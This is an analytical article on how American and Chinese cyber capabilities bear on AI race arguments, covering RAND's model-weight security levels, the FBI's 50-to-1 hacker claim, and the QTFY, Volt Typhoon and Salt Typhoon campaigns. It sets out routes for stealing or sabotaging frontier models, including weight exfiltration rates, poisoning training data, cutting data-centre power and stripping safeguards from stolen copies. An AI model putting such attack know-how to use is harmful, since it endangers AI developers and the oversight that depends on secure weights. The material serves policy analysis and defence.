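# Comparisons of American and Chinese cyber power in arguments about an AI race

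## What a comparison of cyber power measures, and why AI race arguments need one

Cyber power is a country's ability to break into others' computer systems to spy or disrupt, and to keep intruders out of its own. Governments and research institutes have compared American and Chinese cyber power for years, mostly with war and espionage in mind. The comparison now also matters to debates about artificial intelligence (AI), because an advanced AI system is stored as a computer file that an intruder who reaches it can copy.

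Many writers on AI policy describe the United States and China as rivals in a race to build the most capable systems, with American companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic in front. A race argument draws a conclusion about what a country should do with AI from its position relative to the rival. Race arguments that turn on hacking usually take four steps:

1. China hacks foreign governments and companies on a large scale.
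2. It can therefore take AI systems from the American companies that build them.
3. The American lead in AI is therefore insecure.
4. The United States should therefore adopt a certain policy.

The best-known version of this argument is *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. Each inference in the argument needs its own evidence. Many break-ins at poorly defended firms do not show that the same hackers could steal from a well-defended one, and a successful theft closes a gap only if the thief can use what it stole.

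The last step follows least closely from the others. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher argue in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (2026) that Washington must treat the security of the leading AI companies as a national security responsibility and stop leaving it to private business decisions. RAND, an American research organisation, has outlined four ways to raise security, ranging from government-enforced standards to self-regulation with help from the intelligence agencies. But someone could accept the first three steps and conclude instead that the United States should slow down, since China will soon have whatever American companies build.

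### Four questions, and what decides them

"Who is better at hacking?" is too coarse a question for these arguments. They depend on four narrower ones:

- Can China steal from American AI developers?
- Can China sabotage their work?
- Can the United States steal from Chinese AI developers?
- Can the United States sabotage theirs?

Comparisons of cyber power can give different answers for theft and sabotage. A country that is behind has more to gain from theft than a country that is ahead. Stealing a model is pointless if its developer has published it for anyone to download. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) observes that guarding particular copies of such a model no longer has any value. Sabotage could still hurt that developer by damaging work in progress.

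Each answer depends on the attacker's skill, the defender's security, and how much priority the attacker gives the target. A ranking of attackers covers only their skill.

An invented example shows how much that leaves out. Suppose country A has better hackers than country B. Against a company with ordinary security, each operation by A has a 40% chance of success and each operation by B has a 20% chance. A ranking would correctly put A first. But A's leading AI company has only ordinary security, while B's keeps its models on isolated machines, which cuts A's chance to 5% per attempt. If each country makes four independent attempts in a year, A has about a 19% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95⁴) and B has about 59% (1 − 0.8⁴). If B makes AI its top priority and tries ten times, its chance rises to about 89%. Real attempts are not independent, since a failed one may alert the defender,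 but the weaker attacker is still more likely to succeed in this case because its target is less secure and it makes more attempts.

A comparison that takes all of this into account is a net assessment. It weighs each side's strengths against the other's weaknesses instead of listing one side's capabilities. Published rankings of national cyber power, which showed American superiority in 2021 and parity in 2026, can inform a net assessment but cannot replace one.

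A strong motive to protect something is not enough to keep it safe. The talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* cites the F-35 fighter. The United States spent more than $50 billion on the aircraft's intellectual property alone and had every reason to guard it, but China still stole many of the plans. The case shows that a motivated state can steal from a rich defender. We can't infer a success rate from it, because nobody outside the two governments knows how many similar attempts failed.

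### Espionage, pre-positioning and sabotage

Reports of "Chinese hacking" or "American hacking" cover three activities. Cyber espionage means entering computer systems to copy information. Pre-positioning means gaining and keeping access to a system to be able to disrupt it later, such as during a war. Sabotage, where AI is concerned, means damaging or slowing a rival's work, for example by corrupting the data a model learns from or cutting the power to a data centre during training.

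Espionage, hidden access kept for later use, and sabotage all begin with the same break-in, and an intruder may not yet have decided which one to pursue. They differ in what counts as success. A spy who has copied a file keeps the gain even if the victim discovers the theft the next day. Hidden access to a power grid is useful only until the defender finds and removes it. Sabotage has to do enough damage to matter, and the victim may repair it or retaliate. A long record of espionage is therefore good evidence that a country can break into networks, but weak evidence that it could set back a rival's AI programme by months.

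The distinction also limits what the standard measure of AI security can show. That measure comes from RAND's 2024 study, which dealt only with the theft, copying or mimicry of models. The study set aside attacks on a model's integrity and availability, and it left out the poisoning of training data because poisoning would be of little use to a thief. A company could therefore score well on RAND's scale and still be open to sabotage.

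### What a thief gets

In most arguments about theft, the target is a model's weights, the numbers it acquires in training that encode what it can do. The weights are the product of all the developer's spending on computing, data and research. RAND cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. Running a finished model costs far less. RAND estimated under half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. Someone who had the weights would need only enough chips to run the model and its architecture, the structure into which the numbers fit, which an expert might work out from the weights.

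The thief also escapes the developer's supervision. A company that sells access to a model over the internet can watch for misuse and cut off a customer, but it cannot do either with a stolen copy. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, warns that an adversary could strip the safeguards from the copy and pass it on. The agenda also says that theft could erase years of technological advantage and worsen race dynamics.

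A stolen model gives the thief only the victim's position on the day of the theft. To stay level, the thief must steal again or learn to build the next model, so know-how matters as much as the model file. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended RAND's earlier work to the techniques behind the models. Across language models from 2012 to 2023, better techniques halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so a rival that learned the current methods could skip a good deal of work.

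Know-how is also harder to guard than model weights. A leading model's weights fill terabytes and can be kept on a few watched servers, but someone may be able to explain a technique in one conversation. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted worried most about human intelligence: bribes, planted job candidates, and employees who talk too freely at conferences. Counts of hackers don't measure that kind of spying, through which a country could lose much of its lead without any break-in.

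The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. RAND had earlier counted one leak of a leading model, arguably two, citing press reports about Meta and the French company Mistral. The lack of confirmed thefts is only mildly reassuring, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

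### RAND's scale

Most people now discuss the problem in terms from *Securing AI Model Weights*, which draws on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. The paper sorts attacks into five classes by the resources behind them and defines five corresponding security levels (SL1 to SL5). The team sizes and budgets below are upper limits for a single operation.

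| Level | Attacker's resources | Typical operations | What a defence at this level should achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person with limited expertise, several days, $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | Likely stops amateur attempts |
| 2 | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 | Professional hackers seizing an opportunity | Likely stops most such efforts |
| 3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; also insiders | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Likely stops syndicates and insiders |
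| 4 | 100 people with varied skills, one year, $10 million, plus state infrastructure | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Likely stops most of these operations |
| 5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, $1 billion | The few operations that the most capable states rank highest | Could "plausibly be claimed" to stop most of them |

The RAND paper uses "likely" for its claims up to level 4 but calls its claim about level 5, the highest level, only plausible.

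The scale grades operations, so one country can appear in several rows. RAND estimated that the top cyber nations can each run more than 100 level 4 operations a year, but only a handful at level 5. Whether an American company faces a Chinese operation with 100 people or with 1,000 therefore depends on how highly Beijing ranks AI among its intelligence targets, and measuring Chinese skill won't reveal that ranking.

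The step from level 3 to level 4 is large in practice. At level 3, a company keeps its weights in centrally managed storage, lets staff use them only through software that makes copying difficult, and runs a programme to detect disloyal insiders. At level 4, it isolates the storage and installs hardware that caps how fast data can leave. The cap works because the weights are so large. At one megabyte per second, two terabytes would take about 23 days to get out.

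RAND also had experts score, from 1 to 5, how feasible each of 38 methods of attack would be for each class of attacker. The scores assume the victim is an average technology company with level 1 security, so they compare attackers against a fixed defence, as a ranking does, and don't estimate the odds of stealing from OpenAI. The experts agreed fairly well about amateurs and criminals, but much less about attackers at levels 4 and 5, the ones that matter for an argument about China.

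### Where the leading developers stand in 2026

Outside assessments put the security of the leading American companies at about level 3. On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. Two people familiar with the matter placed both companies "at or just below" that level, according to Faisal's account, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (2026). Brianna Rosen, who used to work at the National Security Council and has researched how well the two companies protect themselves, told the newspaper that this was well below the level needed to protect against China. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an analysis of the companies' internal models, also puts their security at broadly level 3.

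Anthropic objected that RAND had made its assessments without access to Anthropic's internal systems. This is a fair criticism of the method, since outsiders can miss both safeguards and holes, but it does less to weaken the conclusion. According to Faisal, Anthropic's own risk report of August 2026 described sophisticated insiders, and states that use new chains of zero-days (software flaws unknown to the software's maker), as "out of scope" for its current safeguards. Anthropic added that no leading developer could withstand these attackers. RAND's level 3 is supposed to cover insiders, so this admission fits the "just below" assessment fairly well.

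The risk report also covered a lapse at Anthropic's suppliers. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to get a key to Anthropic's models, including Mythos Preview, one of its most capable. They had access for several weeks, and Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip. Nobody took the models' weights. The contractors could only query the models, so the episode is evidence of weak control over suppliers, not that a thief could reach the weights.

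Companies' stated goals are mostly modest too. Some developers commit to protecting weights against criminal syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public security commitment, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Google DeepMind bases its recommendations on a model's capabilities. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes its framework as recommending security level 2 for a model that could greatly assist cyberattacks. Such a model might interest well-resourced states, but the framework reasons that higher security would hold back innovation too much. It recommends level 4 for a model that automates AI research, provided the whole field adopts that level together.

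All these ratings concern theft from developers outside China, so they help answer only one of the four questions. They all suggest that a determined Chinese operation would probably meet defences designed for a weaker attacker. It is uncertain how soon this could change. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, reported that OpenAI had recruited from the CIA. Security specialists have also drafted an *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which cites American government rules for classified facilities and radio-shielded rooms. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the top two levels of protection for know-how to restrict researchers' travel and communication, and doubt that companies could implement every measure without government help.

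## The FBI's claim that Chinese hackers outnumber its cyber staff 50 to 1

On 27 April 2023 Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, asked a House of Representatives subcommittee for a larger budget. He said that even if every FBI cyber agent and intelligence analyst worked only on China, Chinese hackers would still outnumber the bureau's cyber personnel "by at least 50 to 1". According to Rev's *FBI Director Wray Appears Before House Committee to Discuss Agency Budget Transcript* (2023), he also said that China's hacking programme was bigger than that of "every other major nation combined" and that China had stolen more American personal and corporate data than all other nations together.

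Wray was asking for 192 more cyber positions and about $63 million. Warminsky, in *China's hackers outnumber FBI cyber staff 'at least 50 to 1'*, breaks the positions down into 31 special agents, 8 intelligence analysts and 153 professional staff, although Semafor described them all as agents. The House had just passed a bill that one Democratic member estimated would cut funding for agencies like the FBI by 22%. When the member asked what such a cut would do, Wray repeated the claim about the size of China's programme. A director defending a budget has good reason to pick the most striking comparison available, which doesn't make the comparison false but is a reason to check what Wray was comparing.

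Wray repeated the ratio to House appropriators in April 2024, according to NTD's *Wray* (2024). By then the FBI wanted only 12 more cyber positions and $7 million. Its *FY 2025 President's Budget Request* (2024) puts the reasons for the request in a classified addendum.

Some retellings turned Wray's ratio between China and one American agency into a ratio between two countries. Potomac Officers Club wrote in *FBI Seeks Budget Increase in Fiscal 2024 to Address Cyber Capability Gaps* that Chinese hackers outnumber "U.S. hackers" 50 to 1. Straight Arrow News used the headline *Chinese Hackers Outnumber US Cyber Agents 'By at Least 50 to 1'*. Anyone arguing about an AI race would need the national ratio, which Wray did not give.

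### What 50 to 1 comes to

Wray's opening statement didn't say how many hackers China has, but we can work out a number from the size of the FBI's cyber staff. Bryan Vorndran, then head of the FBI's Cyber Division, told Congress in 2022 that the bureau had more than 800 cyber-trained agents, a figure quoted in The Cipher Brief's *Targeting FBI Budget Makes Us More Vulnerable on Cyber*. In SpyCast's *The FBI & Cyber*, an interview from the same year, Vorndran said that "right near a thousand" people work only on cybercrime. An older audit by the Justice Department's inspector general gives 1,333 full-time positions in the FBI's main cyber programme for fiscal 2014, including 756 agents.

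| Who counts as FBI cyber staff | People | Implied minimum of Chinese hackers |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber-trained agents, 2022 | 800 | 40,000 |
| Everyone working only on cybercrime, 2022 | 1,000 | 50,000 |
| Positions in the main cyber programme, 2014 | 1,333 | about 67,000 |
| Cyber-trained agents plus all FBI intelligence analysts | about 4,000 | about 200,000 |

The last row is there because Wray's phrase "cyber agents and intel analysts" could include every intelligence analyst at the bureau. In Senate testimony the following month, Wray (2023) listed 3,215 analyst positions in the budget request. But the sentence containing that phrase ends with "FBI cyber personnel", so he probably meant only the analysts who work on hacking. The best guess at his minimum is therefore 40,000 to 50,000.

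If there were 50,000 hackers, the 39 additional agents and analysts he asked for would have lowered the ratio only from 50 to 1 to about 48 to 1.

Counting American cyber staff outside the FBI changes the ratio much more. Cyber Command, the part of the armed forces that fights in computer networks, built its Cyber Mission Force as 133 teams with about 6,200 people. 50,000 Chinese hackers would outnumber that force about 8 to 1, or 7 to 1 if we add the FBI's thousand. The National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications, keeps the size of its staff secret. If we assume for illustration that 10,000 of its people work on hacking or on defending against it, adding them brings the ratio below 3 to 1.

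The FBI is an odd choice for comparing national strength, because its agents mostly do a different job from the Chinese hackers. FBI agents trace intruders, warn victims and build criminal cases, although the bureau also runs some operations inside hostile networks. The closest American equivalents of China's hackers work at the NSA and Cyber Command. Vorndran named both, along with the civilian cyber defence agency CISA, as the FBI's main partners in government. He also pointed out that private companies own 90% of America's critical infrastructure and see threats before the government does. Wray's ratio doesn't include their security staff, or those at OpenAI and Anthropic.

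The claim that China's programme exceeds every other major nation's combined is even harder to check. Wray did not say whether he was measuring people, money or operations. Taken literally, "every other major nation" includes the United States, and nobody could test the claim without access to the NSA's secret figures. If he meant only America's other adversaries, the claim does not compare China with the United States.

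### Who counts as a hacker

China's state hackers work mainly for the Ministry of State Security (MSS), a civilian intelligence service, and the People's Liberation Army (PLA), which in April 2024 dissolved its Strategic Support Force and created a separate Cyberspace Force. Neither the MSS nor the PLA publishes a count of its hackers.

Private companies do much of the hacking under contract. One company, i-Soon, had two contracts in 2019 with an MSS unit in Guangxi province. The Justice Department later charged 12 Chinese nationals, including contract hackers and law enforcement officers, and described a "hacker-for-hire ecosystem" that served China's police and intelligence services. Contractors make a headcount difficult because the same person may work for the MSS one month and for a private customer the next.

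New recruits come through universities, practice ranges, militia units and hacking contests. CSIS's *Why China Is Now a Peer Competitor to the United States*, which compares the two countries partly on scale, puts this talent pipeline in "the hundreds of thousands". It also mentions "thousands of actors" who use China's stealthier methods against foreign networks. Both figures could be right, because a student who enters a contest is part of the pipeline but may never attack anyone. Wray's claim implies 40,000 to 50,000 hackers, which falls between the two figures.

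Even within a single operation, it is unclear whom to count as a hacker, because only one of the people involved may touch the victim's system. Someone has to find a flaw in the target's software and write an exploit, the code that takes advantage of it. Others run the computers that hide where the attack comes from, enter the network, and read what is copied.

A count of hackers also understates China's capability because it leaves out engineers who report software flaws under Chinese rules. Since September 2021, companies that make network products have had to report flaws to the industry ministry within 48 hours of discovering them. American agencies report that by then a state testing centre was also passing flaws to the Ministry of State Security (MSS) for review before publication. The MSS can therefore learn of a flaw before the potential victims do, so an engineer who reports one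 in good faith can end up helping the hackers.

### QTFY, a contractor at work

On 26 August 2026 the Justice Department seized internet domains that a Chinese contractor group called QTFY used to run its hacking tools. The group belongs to Nanjing Xinjiuwei Network Technology, a company founded in 2018. On the same day the FBI, the NSA and Cyber Command's Cyber National Mission Force published an unusually detailed account of the group's work, *China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure* (2026). It lists two units of the Ministry of State Security (MSS) among the company's business contacts and former members of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) among the hackers. The MSS and the PLA were the tools' main users, according to the affidavit described in The Record's *US takes down alleged Chinese hacking tools*. The FBI said that QTFY also had customers outside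 the Chinese government.

QTFY's scanning platform, QScan, looked for weak points across the internet. A central server sent tasks to a pool of rented computers, most of them outside China. These computers probed websites and network equipment, sometimes tried an exploit, and sent the results to a second server. The platform had more than 200 exploits, and on one day in 2024 it processed over two million tasks.

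Some of the weak points were in internet-connected devices, such as home routers and security cameras, which QTFY took over and used as relays. Its second platform, QTRouter, passed a hacker's traffic through the relays, so an intrusion directed from China could appear to come from a house near the victim. Chinese government staff used QTRouter too. *The Infrastructure Quartermaster*, by Lumen, the network company that had tracked the group, presents QTFY as a supplier to other Chinese spies. A supplier like this helps hackers it doesn't employ get more done.

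The advisory lists a sample of QTFY's operations, with 23 entries from May 2018 to June 2026. Eight describe failed attempts to break into targets including the Department of Energy, the Department of Health and Human Services, a children's hospital, a semiconductor company and, in March 2026, the Senate. The Record wrote of an "attack" on the Senate, but according to the advisory the hackers scanned its systems and did not gain access.

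Other entries describe clear successes. In 2021 QTFY installed remote-control software on Taiwanese energy systems. In May 2024 it used a flaw in a Check Point network gateway and copied data from more than 300 organisations worldwide, including American defence contractors, financial institutions and universities. Many of the remaining entries record that QTFY used an exploit without stating whether it worked. We can't calculate a success rate from a sample like this.

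The entry most relevant to theft from AI developers is from September 2024, when QTFY used zero-days in a product made by the software company Ivanti at three Department of Energy laboratories, two federal health agencies and an American maker of security devices. QTFY had just taken part in a Chinese exercise in which hackers attack the country's own infrastructure to test its defences. The timing suggests that the flaws came from the exercise, but doesn't prove it.

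The Ivanti case shows that a private contractor had zero-days to use against American research laboratories, so the zero-day attacks that Anthropic called out of scope for its safeguards don't come only from the Chinese state's own units. But the advisory doesn't describe what, if anything, QTFY took from the laboratories, and it lists no AI developer among the targets.

### Counting attempts instead of people

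*Dark models* (Lee, 2026) reports that Taiwan's National Security Bureau recorded an average of 2.4 million attempted intrusions a day against government networks in 2024, and gives a figure of 2.63 million a day for 2025. Lee heard the 2024 figure in almost every meeting on a visit to Taiwan in July 2026, and nobody there seemed alarmed by it.

A couple of million events a day is ordinary traffic for automated tools, which helps to explain the calm. Wray told the House subcommittee in 2023 that the FBI blocked about 15 million unauthorised connections to its own systems each week, or roughly 2.1 million a day. QScan, one contractor's software, processed over two million tasks in a day. These counts and Taiwan's probably follow different rules, so they don't show that the FBI is under as much pressure as Taiwan's government.

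A single automated probe can count as an attempt. A slow, careful operation against a single ministry might add very little to the total, or nothing if the defenders never notice it. The rise of about 10% from 2024 to 2025 is meaningful only if the bureau counted the same networks in the same way in both years. The number of attempts can also grow without any new hackers. Lee cites a Taiwanese security firm's finding that Chinese state-affiliated groups more than doubled their attacks after they began using open-weight AI models for part of the work.

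### What a large workforce can do

Having more hackers does let China attack more targets. QTFY kept the results of nearly a decade of internet scanning in a database. When someone discovered a new flaw, the group could look up who used the affected product and attack them before they installed a fix. The Check Point operation probably reached more than 300 organisations because so many ran the same vulnerable gateway.

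Size also lets hackers return to targets that have kept them out, possibly with better tools. QTFY failed to get into the Department of Energy's network in 2018 and the health department's in 2020. In September 2024 it used its zero-days against three of the energy department's laboratories and two agencies within the health department.

Lost equipment is also quick to replace. Uren (2026) counts QTFY's relay network as the third Chinese one that the United States had disrupted since December 2023 (*China's Private-Sector Botnets Are Worth Disrupting*). An earlier one operated from May 2020 until September 2024 and contained more than 200,000 hijacked devices, according to the Justice Department's *Court-Authorized Operation Disrupts Worldwide Botnet*. After the first of the three disruptions, a sister network more than doubled in size. The August 2026 seizure disabled QScan and QTRouter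 because QTFY had written the seized domain names into the software. That is a serious inconvenience, but QTFY's programmers can write new software, and the group had kept lists of hijacked devices and their passwords.

These advantages matter much less against one well-guarded company. Two million probes with the same 200 exploits will not get into a network that has fixed all 200 flaws. Attacking many targets may still help indirectly, since a leading AI developer depends on many suppliers and some of them will be slow to install fixes. A hacker who gets into a supplier's network would still need skill and time to reach the model weights from there.

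On RAND's scale, 50,000 hackers would be enough people to staff 500 level 4 operations of 100 people at once, or 50 level 5 operations of 1,000. Yet RAND estimates that even the top cyber nations can carry out only a handful of level 5 operations a year. The limit must therefore be something other than headcount, most likely rare skills and flaws that defenders don't know about. If China had half as many hackers as Wray implied, or twice as many, its chance of stealing a model from OpenAI or Anthropic would probably be about the same.

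## Volt Typhoon: Chinese access to American infrastructure

Most publicly known Chinese hacking is espionage. The main exception is Volt Typhoon, Microsoft's name for a group of Chinese state hackers who have had access for years to the networks of American power, water, transport and communications companies. American officials believe the group wants to be able to disrupt these services in a war over Taiwan. If so, their access is relevant to whether China could sabotage American AI developers, whose data centres need electricity and cooling.

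### What Microsoft and the agencies found

Microsoft (2023) disclosed the campaign on 24 May 2023. The hackers had broken into organisations in Guam, an American island territory in the western Pacific with large military bases, and elsewhere in the United States. Lostri (2023) reported that agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published a joint warning the same day. Microsoft had only "moderate confidence" that the hackers were working towards disrupting communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis, and it thought they also intended to spy.

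American agencies were more certain by 7 February 2024, when they and their foreign partners published CISA's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*. The American agencies had "high confidence" that Volt Typhoon was pre-positioning itself to disrupt its victims' operations. They had confirmed break-ins at multiple organisations, mainly in communications, energy, transport, and water and wastewater. The group had kept its access to some networks for at least five years, so it had got in by early 2019, more than two years before Microsoft's estimated start of mid-2021.

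A utility usually has an office network, for tasks such as email and billing, and separate control systems that run pumps, valves and switches. Volt Typhoon mostly broke into office networks, but it looked for ways to reach the control systems from there. In one confirmed case the hackers reached a control system and could have moved to a second. At a water utility they spent nine months working their way to a server with information on treatment plants, wells and an electrical substation, according to The Record's *CISA, FBI warn of China-linked hackers pre-positioning for 'destructive cyberattacks'*. The agencies did not report any disruption.

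### Why the hackers were hard to see

Once inside a network, Volt Typhoon rarely used malware, which is what security software often looks for. The hackers stole passwords, signed in as employees and used administrative tools already on the victim's systems, a practice known as living off the land. They may sometimes have avoided using stolen passwords outside working hours so as not to trigger an alert.

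They also hid their location by sending traffic through hijacked routers in homes and small offices, as the users of QTFY's relays did.

The same methods make the hackers hard to remove. A victim has to find and change every stolen password, not just delete a malicious program, and Volt Typhoon kept returning to steal new passwords. According to CISA, the hackers probably copied the password database from three servers at one organisation over four years.

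In December 2023 American authorities, acting under a court order, deleted malware from hundreds of American routers that the hackers had hijacked to hide where they were coming from. Most were old Cisco and NetGear models that no longer received security updates. The authorities also cut the routers' connection to the rest of the hijacked network, but the Justice Department's *U.S. government disrupts botnet People's Republic of China used to conceal hacking* warned that an owner could undo this protection by restarting the router. The operation made it harder for the hackers to hide, but it did not affect the passwords they had already stolen from utilities.

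### A small utility in Massachusetts

The best-documented victim is the Littleton Electric Light and Water Departments, a public utility serving two Massachusetts towns. Volt Typhoon was in its systems from February 2023 until shortly before Thanksgiving that year, according to WaterISAC's *Dragos Case Study of Volt Typhoon's Breach* (2025). The hackers got in through a year-old firewall flaw and collected information about the utility's control systems. They did not get into those systems because the utility kept them on a separate network, according to MITRE's *Dark Reading*.

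The published account comes from Dragos, a security company that helped the utility and used the case to promote its product. Its praise for the product is therefore less reliable, but the basic facts are plausible and fit what the agencies found elsewhere. CISA had already noted that some victims were small organisations with limited security. Littleton had few resources and had left a known flaw open, so the hackers did not need exceptional skill to get in. An ordinary precaution still kept them away from the most important equipment, even though they had about 300 days to reach it.

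### Whether the access persists

Volt Typhoon was still active in 2026. Lumen's *Silent Train* (2026) describes how the group replaced its router network with short-lived chains of hijacked home, office and business devices. Lumen first saw regular use of these chains in November 2023, a month before the American clean-up. The hackers use each chain against one target, then erase their tracks and discard it. Kapko's *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon's covert, ephemeral network* (2026) reports that they can build another chain in less than two minutes and that their sessions average about four hours.

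Over three years Lumen notified hundreds of victims, including telephone companies, defence contractors, universities, and energy and water providers. Its work helped to uncover at least four zero-days that the group had used, and probably a fifth, in software that companies use to manage whole networks. Kovacs (2026), in *Cisco SD-WAN Zero-Day Exploitation Tied to Volt Typhoon's 'Silent Train' Network*, reports that Cisco's researchers separately tied key-stealing malware to overlapping infrastructure. DiMolfetta (2026), in *China's 'Volt Typhoon' quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown*, cites sources who said that Energy Department facilities were also affected.

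These findings show that the group keeps gaining access to American networks, but not how many of the footholds from 2024 remain. Hackers who log in for a few hours with a stolen password may be absent when a defender looks and return the next week, so a search that finds nothing is weak evidence that they are gone. Michael Horka, Lumen's lead researcher, told Kapko that the company's observations were incomplete. CSIS concluded in 2026 that neither the United States nor its allies could say with confidence which of their networks China was able to disrupt.

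### Preparation for war, or espionage?

The American interpretation relies largely on what the hackers did after they got in. Spies normally copy documents, but in the break-ins that the agencies investigated, the hackers mapped the network, stole passwords and then did little except return over the years to check that their access still worked. The files they took included diagrams of control equipment and switchgear. It is hard to see why a foreign government would want these from a small utility unless it was thinking of interfering with the equipment.

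The campaign as a whole seems to have included espionage as well as pre-positioning. Horka told Zetter (2026), in *Silent Train*, that the hackers had copied documents about military operations, and that he thought they were combining the two. The agencies, however, had written in 2024 that the group's behaviour did not fit traditional espionage. The accounts probably differ because they cover different victims. The agencies drew on investigations at infrastructure companies, which hold few secrets of interest to a spy, while Lumen also saw operations against defence contractors and universities that do military research.

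The link to Taiwan is an inference, mainly from where the victims are. Some are in Guam, which would be an important base for American forces in a war over Taiwan. Lumen found that the group most often targeted Hawaii, California and Texas. California and Texas are weak evidence of the link, because they are the two most populous states and would appear near the top of almost any list of American victims. Hawaii is better evidence, because it has only about 1.4 million people but is home to the headquarters of American forces in the Pacific.

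The inference also fits what is known of Chinese military planning. Ferren writes in *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy Fundamentally Misunderstands China's Threat* that the PLA's doctrine combines hacking with physical attacks from the start of a war. He reads the pre-positioning as preparation to disrupt American command and delay troop deployments. That would not explain an interest in Littleton, which is far from the Pacific. A desire to cause public panic might explain it, and MeriTalk reports that American intelligence agencies listed this as one purpose of such attacks in their 2025 threat assessment.

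### China's denial and the Geneva remarks

China publicly denies responsibility. Its officials have usually blamed criminals or called the accusations exaggerated, according to The Tribune's *China privately admitted to US infrastructure cyberattacks*. In 2024 China's National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center claimed that American agencies had made up the story of a state-backed group, partly to get more money from Congress.

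American agencies probably did not invent Volt Typhoon, because inventing it would have required the cooperation of Microsoft, Lumen, Dragos, a small-town utility and the agencies of five countries. They could more easily have been mistaken about who was behind real break-ins, but a criminal group seeking money would be unlikely to keep access to a water company for years while doing almost nothing with it. Still, American agencies benefit from alarming stories, and Wray was asking for a larger budget when he gave his ratio of 50 to 1. The agencies also made themselves easier to doubt by publishing few details to support their descriptions of the group's sophistication, as Zetter points out.

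At a secret meeting in Geneva in December 2024, Chinese officials departed from their public position and linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in Schneier on Security's *China Sort of Admits to Being Behind Volt Typhoon*. The newspaper described the remarks as "indirect and somewhat ambiguous", but most of the American delegation took them as an admission, and the Americans understood them as a warning to stay out of a conflict over Taiwan.

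The account depends on two anonymous observers, according to Cyber Daily, and neither government has published a record of the meeting. The account is still some evidence that China was responsible, since a government that had nothing to do with the break-ins would have little reason to connect them to its main dispute with Washington. It is much weaker evidence of what China could switch off. Once the United States had discovered the campaign, China could gain by letting American officials worry about it, and a government that wants to deter a rival may exaggerate what it can do.

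### From utilities to AI data centres

None of this evidence connects Volt Typhoon directly to AI. CISA and Lumen list the victims' sectors, which include energy, water and IT services, but not AI developers or data centres. Anyone who cites the campaign as evidence that China could sabotage American AI therefore has to argue that the hackers could do so through the services that data centres depend on.

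The agencies come closest to describing a threat to AI data centres when they warn that the hackers could use their access to manipulate the heating and cooling of server rooms. AI chips give off so much heat that a data centre without cooling has to shut them down. But the agencies were describing infrastructure organisations. To do the same to an AI data centre, hackers would have to break into its cooling controls, which may be much better protected than a small utility's.

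Cutting the electricity is the more obvious route. The hackers would need access to the particular utility that supplies the data centre. They would then have to get from its office network into its control systems, which they did not manage at Littleton, and cause a blackout that the operators couldn't quickly reverse. Ferren stresses that every American operation of this kind against China needs intelligence and tools made for its target, and the same is true of Chinese operations against the United States. The data centre may also have batteries, generators or its own power plant.

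Even a blackout caused by a cyberattack might not delay an AI developer much. Developers save copies of a model during training so that they can resume after a failure. A company that saves its model every hour and loses power for two days would lose at most 49 hours, plus the time it takes to restart. Those 49 hours are a little over 2% of a 90-day training run. A delay of months would probably require lasting physical damage, for example to large power transformers, which can take more than a year to replace.

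China would also have to be willing to use its access. An attack on a utility would expose the hackers' methods, set off searches in other networks and risk retaliation. If China is saving the access for a war over Taiwan, it would have good reason not to use it in peacetime to slow an AI company. It might do so anyway if it came to see the American lead in AI as a threat on the scale of such a war. In a war, it might cut power to data centres as part of a wider attack.

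The campaign is weaker evidence that Chinese hackers could steal model weights, because hackers who can break into a utility through an old firewall flaw may not be able to get past the defences of OpenAI or Anthropic. The zero-days that Lumen helped to uncover are more worrying, because a flaw in network-management software could give hackers a way into a developer or one of its suppliers.

They would then have to get the weights out, and Volt Typhoon's relay chains are poorly suited to very large files. If the slowest device in a chain can upload 20 megabits per second, a plausible speed for a home connection, a four-hour session could carry 36 gigabytes. To copy a two-terabyte model, the hackers would need more than 50 such sessions or a faster route. Documents that explain how to train the next model could easily be sent in one session.

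## Salt Typhoon: Chinese espionage in telephone networks

Salt Typhoon is the usual name for a group of Chinese state hackers who spied on telephone and internet companies in the United States and dozens of other countries. The group copied data, unlike Volt Typhoon, which mostly left its access to utilities unused. The campaign is relevant to AI because some of the largest American companies did not notice the hackers for months or years, and AI developers might also fail to notice an intrusion.

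### What the hackers took

American officials began investigating the breaches in late spring 2024, according to Axios' *Telcos struggle to boot Chinese hackers from networks* (2024). On 13 November the FBI and CISA confirmed that hackers linked to China had stolen customers' call records, which show who called whom and when but not what they said, from several telephone companies. The hackers had also accessed the private communications of "a limited number" of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied some information about court-ordered surveillance.

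That surveillance runs through systems that American carriers have been required by law to build into their networks since 1994, so that the authorities can tap a line with a legal order. The hackers breached these systems at several carriers, according to Defense One's *Salt Typhoon hackers targeted over 80 countries, FBI says* (2025). The systems hold wiretap requests against suspected criminals and spies. Someone in Chinese intelligence who read the requests might learn which Chinese agents the FBI was watching, though the joint statement did not say so.

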